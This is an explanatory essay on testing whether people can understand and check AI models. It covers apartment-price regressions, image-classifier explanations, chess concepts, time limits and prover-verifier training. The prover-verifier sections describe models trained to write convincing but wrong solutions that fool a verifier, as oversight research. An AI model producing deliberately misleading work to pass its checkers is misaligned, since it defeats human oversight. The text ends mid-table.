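A reader should flag an output when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If one summary in ten is wrong, and judging a wrong summary correctly matters as much as judging a right one correctly, $\beta^*$ is 9. If judging a wrong summary correctly matters nine times as much, $\beta^*$ falls to 1.

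When a test has few errors, a reader may find them all without flagging any correct outputs. With five errors and 15 correct outputs, that reader has rates of 1 and 0, for which $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total, which gives rates of 5.5/6 and 0.5/16 and a sensitivity of 3.25. A reader who also made no mistakes on ten times as many outputs would score 5.05, so scores near the top are comparable only between tests of the same length. The formulas also assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses $A'$, a sensitivity measure that does not rely on normal curves.

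Testers also have to control which aids readers use. When Peh and colleagues gave their AI model a draft with planted errors and the source document, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An online participant who pastes the material into an assistant could therefore pass the test without reading it. The interface matters too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interface design and too little presentation time among the reasons people miss signs of faulty output.

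### Easier to predict, harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at correcting its mistakes. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

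Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw a clear model, with its coefficients displayed, and others saw one with its coefficients hidden. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prices for all but one of the apartments in the first experiment, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model looked. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, including those that the two-input model did not use.

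In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's price, saw the model's price, and then estimated what the apartment sold for themselves. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. The researchers had invented the apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that the model's price was much too high. They measured correction by how far a participant's own estimate was from the model's price.

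Participants who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing the model's prices. Their average error was $129,000 lower than the worst group's, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. But participants who saw a clear model corrected its price for the overpriced apartment less than those who saw a hidden one. Going by the published variance table, this difference was small, at about $37,000 or 0.19 standard deviations. The clear two-input group, though best at predicting the model, hardly corrected it on average, with a mean estimate of $1.48 million.

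The evidence from the other unusual apartment, which had sold for $649,000, is mixed. Participants with a clear model stayed about as close to the model's price as those with a hidden model, but their estimates were less accurate. Participants with no model were more accurate than any group that had one.

A general habit of accepting the model's prices probably doesn't explain these results. On the ten ordinary apartments, where following the model would have helped, participants with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-input model, and participants with the clear eight-input model followed it least.

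### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the coefficients gave them too much to look at. The table compares the results for the three-bathroom apartment across the experiments. The effect sizes are calculated from the reported test statistics, and a positive number means that people with clear models corrected them less.

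| Experiment | People compared | Design | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Participants guess the model's price first | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Same, with prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Participants price every apartment before they see the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Participants do not guess the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Same, with a message about the unusual rooms | 0.00 |

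The second experiment shows that New York's high prices did not cause the effect. The third is consistent with overload, because people who had already priced an apartment had looked at its details before any coefficients appeared. But the third experiment also changed what participants saw when they gave their final estimate. In the first two, they saw their own guess at the model's price, and people with the clear two-input model made closer guesses. Those people may have started from that figure, which was too high, and adjusted too little. In the third, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead.

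The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people with the clear model still corrected less, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. A red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms eliminated the difference between the clear and hidden models and made people correct more overall, by about a third of a standard deviation.

These results support the idea that people overlooked the unusual rooms, but they are weaker evidence that the amount of information was the reason. If it were, people who saw the clear eight-input model should have corrected the faulty price the least. But in both of the first two experiments, the group that saw the clear two-input model had the average estimate closest to the faulty price. The message also told people to take the unusual rooms into account, which could help no matter why they had overlooked them. And the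 researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud.

A team that chose among these presentations by forward simulation would pick the clear two-input model, while one that chose by error correction on unusual apartments would prefer a hidden model or would ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model. Hiding the coefficients has a drawback too, because readers with more expertise and time can use them to find mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they noticed the high value per bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit it.

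### Right and wrong image classifications

An image classifier usually comes with an explanation instead of visible coefficients. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people tell right classifications from wrong ones. Its 19 studies each had 50 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Many studies used photographs of birds and left out the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

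Kim and colleagues compared four methods. GradCAM highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a network's classification. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches and displays that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with stored patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. The researchers simplified the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations because the full versions were too complex for participants. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions.

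In the first task, participants saw one classification with its explanation and judged whether the classification was correct. The table gives the results for birds, with sensitivity and criterion calculated from the average rates.

| Method | Wrong classifications rejected | Right classifications rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 32.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
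| BagNet | 42.4% | 24.4% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPNet | 46.4% | 26.8% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 37.2% | 34.0% | 0.09 | 0.37 |

With GradCAM, participants accepted 72.4% of the right classifications but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. All four criteria are positive, so participants tended to accept classifications whether or not they were right. All four sensitivities are far below those of the two loan officers.

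Participants in Kim and colleagues' study too often trusted the model when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the explanations caused this, but the study can't establish that because it had no group without explanations. Without species names, such a group would have had nothing to judge by.

In the second task, participants saw four possible classifications of one image, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. Because they had to choose among the four, a habit of accepting classifications could not affect the score. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With GradCAM, participants picked the correct species for 71.2% of the birds that the model had classified correctly, but for only 26.4% of those it had misclassified. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%.

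The researchers also asked participants which of the same four species the model had chosen. On the misclassified birds, participants with GradCAM identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance, but they were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct species. A heatmap can therefore do well on a test of prediction and poorly on a test of error detection, even with the same photographs.

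Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. In other words, they said they would give up that much accuracy to keep explanations that gave them little help in finding errors.

### Completeness and soundness

Readers can also look for errors in worked solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models to write solutions that are easy to check in this way. They define checkability for a prover, the model that writes the solutions, and a verifier, which accepts or rejects them. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x, z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts solution $z$ and 0 if it rejects it. The definition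 has two parts:

- **Completeness:** for every problem $x$, the solution $\pi(x)$ is correct and $v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** for every problem $x$ and every incorrect solution $z$ that a model of the prover's type could write, $v(x, z) = 0$.

If a person is the verifier, soundness means they catch every wrong solution (a hit rate of 1), even those written to mislead. Completeness means the prover never makes a mistake and the person raises no false alarms on its solutions. No real model or reader fully meets either condition, so Kirchner and colleagues look for high rates instead.

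The experiment used primary-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, checked them, standing in for human readers during training. The prover also spent part of its training writing convincing but wrong solutions so that the verifier would learn to reject them. Over several rounds, the prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.

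For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to reach correct answers. Its solutions became longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether people could check the solutions. They recruited 75 people, gave them 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Participants could not use a calculator, scratch paper or ChatGPT, and were not told whether their judgements were right. The researchers limited each person to four hours of work to reduce the effects of practice and fatigue.

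Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. To achieve this balance, the researchers dropped problems that a model always or never solved, about a third of the problems in each round. They also excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance, so the results describe readers who could do the task at least somewhat.

People were slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correct answers than at judging the starting model's. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their performance dropped most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where checking is most useful. With the checkable model, people became faster and more accurate from one training round to the next. By the end, they judged its solutions about as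 well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than the starting model did.

The results give only overall accuracy on balanced samples, like the 80% that both loan officers scored, so they do not show whether people improved by catching more errors or by rejecting fewer correct solutions. The scoring may also have penalised some careful readers, because Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge the reasoning but counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Someone who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step would have been marked wrong.

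The incorrect solutions in the main study were failed attempts at correct solutions. Only an earlier pilot, with ten people and a one-minute limit, tested deliberately misleading solutions. Participants became worse at judging these as the model's training went on, which suggests that the errors became harder to spot. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month and may simply have become tired, so Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's genuine attempts became easier for people to check, but weak evidence about soundness when people do the checking.

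The verifier's size affected the outcome. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions that were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover the same size as its verifier may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have helped at both extremes.

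### The legibility tax

The checkable model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at 60% and 80%. If a model has to be as easy to check as the starting model, the legibility cost is

$$C = 0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$$

A lower threshold for legibility might reduce the measured loss of accuracy. The model trained only for correct answers became harder to read as training continued, so an earlier version might have passed a less demanding legibility test while still answering more than 60% of problems correctly. Kirchner and colleagues considered stopping early but knew of no principled way to decide when.

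Kirchner and colleagues also warn that their method may overstate the legibility tax, because the model works out its answer in the same text that people check. A student who had to write a clean proof without any rough work would probably solve fewer problems too. They suggest letting one model find the answer in any way it can and training a second to turn the working into a readable solution.

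### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correct answers. They then left it unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier would accept. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. The solver and the translator both started from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model. For comparison, they also trained a single model both to solve the problems and to write checkable solutions, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done.

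| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Joint training | 22.3% |

Rewriting lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about one problem in the test set, while joint training left accuracy 34.7 points below the solver's. Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so they measured only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the tax, and its apparent disappearance is unconfirmed. They showed that a second model can rewrite solutions without changing the answers, but not that people can check the rewritten solutions.

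The small change in accuracy also follows almost directly from the design. The translator loses reward whenever its answer differs from the solver's, and the two matched in 99.8% of test cases. A translator that copied every solution word for word would have kept the solver's 57.0% accuracy without making any solution easier to read.

Kim and Lee offer some evidence of checkability. Wrong solutions that the verifier accepted took longer to find in the second round of training, so the verifier had become harder to fool. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, solutions that were easier for a small verifier to check were also easier for people to check, so the same might happen here. But Kirchner and colleagues' successful verifiers were far smaller relative to the prover than Kim and Lee's, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the solver. The ratios are not strictly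 comparable, because Kirchner and colleagues measured size by computing power.

Kim and Lee observe that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their printed examples shows why that isn't enough. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the reader must find the total. The translator's final version calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the step that adds 42. A deliberately wrong version, also from the last round, does the same calculation and gives 126 as the answer. A hurried reader could easily accept the wrong solution and reject the right one, because only the wrong answer matches the calculation shown.

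The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% also can't be attributed entirely to separating the two tasks. The jointly trained model had no room for rough work before it wrote its solution, and Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They also stopped joint training at the fourth round but trained the translator for eight. Their joint method differed from the original in its models, training objective and several other details, so the 22.3% does not replace the 60% that Kirchner and colleagues reached.

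A tester could check whether the legibility tax is gone by showing readers the solver's original solutions and the rewritten ones, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each set, and comparing readers' sensitivity on the two sets. The wrong answers matter because the solver gets 43% of the problems wrong and the translator has to keep those answers. If rewriting makes the wrong solutions as convincing as the right ones, readers will accept more of both, and their sensitivity may not improve.

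## Choosing the readers

A legibility score applies to the people who took the test, and to other readers only if they have similar knowledge and want to do similar things with the model. A lender that tests a model on online participants may learn something about how well its loan applicants would understand it, but will learn little about the loan officers who will use the model every day.

### Who will read the model, and why

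At least four kinds of people may have to read a loan model, and they need it for different tasks.

| Reader | What they need to do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Find out what would change the decision, or challenge it | Counterfactual prediction about their own case |
| Loan officer | Decide when to overrule the model | Error detection on ordinary applications |
| Auditor | Check whether the model follows the lender's rules | True-or-false statements about the whole model |
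| Developer | Find faults in the model or its data | Finding faults that the tester has planted |

Applicants are the easiest readers to mislead. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) groups them with patients and job seekers, as people who are affected by a decision but know too little to check it. In the survey's hypothetical example, a system wrongly decides that an emergency patient does not need heart surgery, and its explanation is also wrong. Doctors know enough medicine to resist the explanation, but patients may believe it and suffer irreversible harm. A hospital that tested the explanation only on doctors would miss this risk.

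Requiring a model to be legible to two groups can lower its accuracy more than requiring it for either group alone. Suppose the unconstrained model has an accuracy of 0.92. The best model that loan officers can follow has an accuracy of 0.90, the best one that applicants can follow has 0.89, and the best one that both can follow has 0.84. The legibility cost is 0.02 for officers, 0.03 for applicants and 0.08 for both together. The joint cost can never be lower than the larger of the two single-group costs, because any model that both groups can follow is also one that each group can follow.

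A lender can sometimes avoid the extra cost by writing the same classifier in two forms, such as a table for officers and a set of sentences for applicants. The professional data scientists interviewed for *Gamut*, a study of an interactive tool for reading models, already tailor their explanations to particular audiences. The lender needs to test each form with the group that will read it.

### Three kinds of knowledge

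A loan officer may know a lot about lending but nothing about machine learning, and may never have seen a SHAP chart. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) separates knowledge of the subject from knowledge of AI. Practice with the particular format is a third factor that can affect a reader's score. If a tester recruits "experts" without measuring all three, nobody can tell why the experts did better or worse than other readers.

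The most direct measure of subject knowledge is how well people do the task without the model. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to identify birds on their own before showing them an AI's advice, so the first round recorded each person's existing skill. Job titles and years of experience are easier to collect, but they are less informative about a person's ability at the specific task.

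Researchers usually rely on self-reports to judge readers' machine-learning knowledge. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked data scientists how long they had used machine learning, how much of their daily work involved it, and how familiar they were with tools for interpreting models. They then asked four multiple-choice questions about charts from such a tool, such as which input was the third most important. People with more years of machine learning, or more of it in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Stated familiarity with the tools did not significantly predict accuracy, and all the background questions together explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. A tester who needs readers with practice in a format should therefore test them on a sample chart.

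Readers can also take a general test of chart reading. In *Explaining with Examples* (2021), 360 online participants averaged 18.9 out of 30 on such a test, with a standard deviation of 5.3. These scores help show whether two groups are comparable, but someone who reads bar charts well may still not know what a SHAP value is.

Subject knowledge can make up for lack of practice with a format when the format follows the way people in that field already reason. Users of a bird-identification app, interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), liked explanations that named parts of the bird, because birders identify birds and teach one another this way. They commonly remarked that heatmaps were "just highlighting the bird". One participant doubted that example photographs would help non-experts with difficult species, but only a test on non-experts could confirm this.

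### Lay readers and specialists compared

In a 2021 experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, lay readers did better with text than with pictures. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) contrasts that result with its own finding that readers with high expertise understood text better than a graph, while the format made no detectable difference to non-experts. The graph's designers had tried to suit people at several levels of expertise. The two results differ on who benefits from text, but neither gives testers a reason to assume that a picture will help.

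Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, varied how well people knew the subject. Their 96 participants saw a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits, along with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were familiar and others were in Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity changed how long people spent on right and wrong classifications, how correct they thought the classifications were and how helpful they found the explanations. Because the task was otherwise the same, these differences are unlikely to come from the difficulty of the idea being explained. *Towards Human-centered Design* describes an experiment with two less similar tasks, predicting forest cover and predicting reoffending. The most effective kind of explanation depended on whether people knew the subject, but those tasks also differ in many other ways.

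Specialists may also be less easily misled by a bad explanation. Morrison and colleagues tested this with 136 participants, both experts and non-experts in birds. Participants first tried to identify each bird themselves, then saw the AI's suggested species and an explanation, which was sometimes wrong even when the suggestion was right. Some participants read explanations in words and others saw example photographs, but everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered participants' accuracy, and Baer and colleagues, summarising the study, note that non-experts were affected most.

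The experts' smaller loss helps a team that wants the right species, but it is poor evidence that experts understood the AI, because someone who recognises a bird at sight can ignore the explanation. Scoring the explanation by experts' final answers would credit it with knowledge the experts already had.

Bad explanations can also affect readers after the test ends. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they worked alone. If the readers are trainees, a tester should therefore include a final round without the AI.

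Research with professionals shows no simple relationship between expertise and attitudes to a model. Morrison and colleagues cite an online chess experiment in which greater expertise lowered trust in the AI, and a manufacturing study in which more expert practitioners accepted explanations more readily. They also cite a study of clinicians that found no significant difference between explanations by example and explanations by input, although different types of practitioner preferred different ones. A lender could not use any of these results to predict whether its own officers would accept a model, let alone understand it.

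### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur and colleagues examined whether developers' experience building models makes it unnecessary to test their understanding. They used two popular tools. One draws the curves of an additive model, and the other uses SHAP to show how much each input contributed to the predictions of a large collection of decision trees. The additive model had an accuracy of 0.907 and the trees 0.904, so choosing the additive model would not have reduced accuracy here.

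In the first study, 11 data scientists each explored one of the models, which predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted the kinds of faults that other data scientists had described in interviews. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at 38. They also split federal employees into three categories with different names.

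Participants found an average of 2.5 out of six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted and the questions pointed them to the relevant inputs. Ten of the 11 saw that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only four noticed anything wrong with the ages and only one noticed the duplicate categories. One participant said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and that this "makes sense". Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

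The second study was a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Those who saw the additive model read its charts more accurately than those who saw the SHAP charts, and found the work less demanding. But few people in either group could say what the charts measured. Every chart had an axis for a score, and only 5.6% of participants described that axis accurately on the charts for single predictions, and 1.9% on the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

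Whether the additive model is legible to data scientists therefore depends on the question. Someone can find the third-longest bar in a chart without knowing what its length means. That level of understanding would be enough for a developer who only needs to rank the inputs, but not for one who has to decide whether a spike is large enough to matter.

The survey also tested how critically people read the charts. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less inclined to call it ready for use. Experience helped somewhat, since people who had used machine learning for longer gave lower ratings for readiness, but it didn't guarantee a critical reading. A participant with two months of experience worried about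 the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

These studies had no group that worked without the tools. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added one in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a polished chart may persuade them that they have found one. A tool can therefore fail with the specialists it was built for, and a team that tests only people who have the tool will not detect the failure.

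### The right answer and the model's answer

Specialists such as loan officers have an advantage in a prediction test because they can predict many outputs by judging the applicants instead of the model. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a user expects a system to behave and how it behaves. By that standard, a loan officer's score should depend on what they expect the model to do in cases where they would decide differently.

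The balanced test used by Hase and Bansal, with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, removes this advantage only for a reader who always knows the right answer. Specialists make mistakes, often the same ones as the model. If the officer and the model both wrongly turn down seasonal workers, the officer will correctly predict these model errors without knowing anything about how the model works.

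A better remedy is to record each reader's own decision on every case first, and compare it with the model's output. The tester then looks separately at the cases where the two agree and those where they differ. Here are invented results for two readers who each predicted 100 outputs:

| | Loan officer | Lay reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the reader agrees with the model | 85 | 55 |
| Outputs predicted correctly in those cases | 84 | 40 |
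| Cases where the reader disagrees with the model | 15 | 45 |
| Outputs predicted correctly in those cases | 4 | 30 |
| Overall score | 88% | 70% |
| Average of the two rates | 63% | 70% |

The officer has the higher overall score but mostly predicts that the model will decide as they would. When the model decides differently, the officer is right only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for the lay reader. With a threshold of 80% on the overall score, the model would pass for officers and fail for lay readers, although the lay reader has learned more about it.

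The test should include agreements as well as disagreements. If it contained only disagreements with yes-or-no outputs, a reader who noticed the pattern could score 100% by always giving the opposite of their own decision. Equal numbers of each prevent this, since always following or always reversing one's own judgement scores 50%. Averaging the two rates, as in the last row, has the same effect without discarding any cases. The tester should also leave some time between the two rounds, or readers may remember and repeat their first answers.

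If officers agree with the model on almost everything, there will be few disagreements to test. The tester then has to find more, for instance by running the model on applications that officers have already decided and picking out those where the model's result differs.

### Legible to a handful of people

Chess offers a test of this kind with the strongest specialists available. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people do not have and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

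They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. Each concept came with a set of positions in which AlphaZero's plan depended on it.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished version in the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked its moves in others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates. It removed concepts that patterns in human games could account for about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

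Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
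| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Chess knowledge could not have inflated these scores much, because the puzzles tended to have solutions that strong players would not consider natural. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the black king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to prepare play on the other side of the board.

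The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but a cruder check leaves more doubt. If the scores on the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, and they call the result a proof of concept.

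Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, only one person tested each concept. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some of what AlphaZero has learned is legible to someone, but very little evidence that any given concept is legible to grandmasters in general. The result also depends on the threshold, since all four players pass if they must solve 40% of the new puzzles, but only the second passes if they must solve half.

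Even a perfect result from so few people would leave wide uncertainty. If $n$ readers chosen at random all pass, the share of similar readers who would pass is, with 95% confidence, at least

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 47% for four readers and 90% for 30. The calculation does not cover other kinds of readers, such as club players.

Whether a handful of expert readers is enough depends on the purpose. A handful of grandmasters who learn a new idea can use it in their games, and other players can study those games. If only a handful of people could follow a loan model, applicants and auditors would have to take their word for it. A specialist's existing vocabulary may also help only up to a point. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that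 plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

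## Setting the time limit

A legibility test should give readers about as much time as they will have in practice. If loan officers normally spend a minute on each application, the test should measure what they understand in a minute.

### Limits, budgets and free time

Under a fixed limit per case, the tester chooses how many seconds readers get for every question, such as the 45 seconds per solution in the study by Kirchner and colleagues. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. To set a limit for half of the images, they calculated that the shortest time in which anyone could enter an estimate was about seven seconds, allowing for hand movements and mental preparation. People in a pilot study found that too short,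 so the researchers allowed ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in the pilot. This suited their purpose because such a limit puts nearly everyone under pressure. A tester who wanted to know whether specialists can follow the AI in ordinary work would start from a typical specialist's pace.

The tester also has to decide what happens when time runs out. Cutting readers off leaves some questions unanswered, and the score then depends on whether those count as wrong or as guesses. Rosbach and colleagues accepted late answers but blurred the image once three-quarters of the time had passed. They got an estimate for every image, but some may have taken longer than ten seconds.

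Under a total budget, readers divide a block of time across the whole test as they like. This resembles an officer's working day, when difficult applications take longer than easy ones. But the score depends partly on how well readers plan their time. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a test of whether researchers understand their own papers, with 15 minutes per paper. One participant spent half the available time on the first question. To discourage readers from spending too long on one question, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, combined a total budget with a second clock that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per question.

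Instead of choosing a time limit in advance, a tester can let readers take as long as they want and have the computer record each response time. However, a slow answer may come from a careful, confused or distracted reader. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to identify the goal of a game-playing program. The correlation between their total time and their accuracy was only 0.325, so time accounted for about a tenth of the variance in accuracy.

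### Drawing a curve of score against time

A single limit gives one point on a curve. To draw more of the curve, a tester can give separate groups of readers different limits and plot each group's score. Here are invented scores for loan officers who predict the outputs of two models:

| Limit per case | Scorecard | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 70% | 55% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 84% | 86% |
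| 120 seconds | 85% | 92% |

If straight lines connect the points, the curves cross at about 55 seconds. The scorecard is more legible under shorter limits, and the rule list under longer ones.

Suppose the scorecard has an accuracy of 0.86, the rule list 0.90 and the unconstrained model 0.92, and no other model passes. With a threshold of 80%, nothing passes at 15 seconds, so the legibility cost is undefined. At 30 seconds only the scorecard passes, and the cost is 0.06. At 60 seconds the rule list also passes, and the cost falls to 0.02. If extra time never lowers a score, a longer limit works like a lower threshold and cannot raise the cost.

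Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, measured a crossing of this kind, although they compared ways of working, not models. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. People who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped those who began alone and hardly helped the others. A study with only one time limit would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which limit it used. Two limits are still too few to show where between 10 and 30 minutes the curves cross.

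A tester with free-time data can estimate the curve without recruiting more groups. For each limit $t$, the tester counts the right answers that arrived in time and assumes that readers would have guessed the rest:

$$\hat{S}(t) = P(\text{right, and answered by } t) + g \times P(\text{not answered by } t)$$

Here $g$ is the chance that a guess is right. Suppose readers give 100 answers to yes-or-no questions, 60 of them within 30 seconds, and 54 of those 60 are right. The estimated score at 30 seconds is 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.74. This assumes that readers work at the same pace with or without a limit, which they often don't.

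The accuracy of the answers people happened to give quickly shouldn't be treated as the score under a strict time limit. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's first choices were right 65.4% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than 20. A two-second limit could still lower accuracy, because people may have answered the easy cases quickly and needed the extra time for the hard ones.

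### Rule sets for aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, gave participants unlimited time in order to find out which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to follow. They wrote the rule sets by hand to resemble ones an algorithm might learn. The rules were about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Half of the experiments covered the aliens' food preferences and half their medical treatment. A rule might state that an alien with a rash or aching joints needs antibiotics or vitamins. A dictionary on the screen listed which medicines were antibiotics.

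The researchers varied three kinds of complexity, each in a separate experiment:

- **Size:** the rule set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, and each rule's output had two or five terms.
- **New concepts:** the rule set used one, three or five combinations of symptoms or circumstances as intermediate concepts. It either gave each combination a name and defined it on its own line, or wrote the combination out inside the rules.
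- **Repetition:** the facts that described the alien appeared two, three, four or five times in the rules.

Every participant did three tasks. In simulation, they chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In verification, they judged whether a suggested food or medicine fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

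Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each combination of topic and kind of complexity, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. The researchers excluded those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on one question, which left 367. The results therefore describe people who could already handle simple logic.

The table shows how much time each change added. It covers only correct answers.

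| Change to the rule set | Medical treatment | Food |
|---|---|---|
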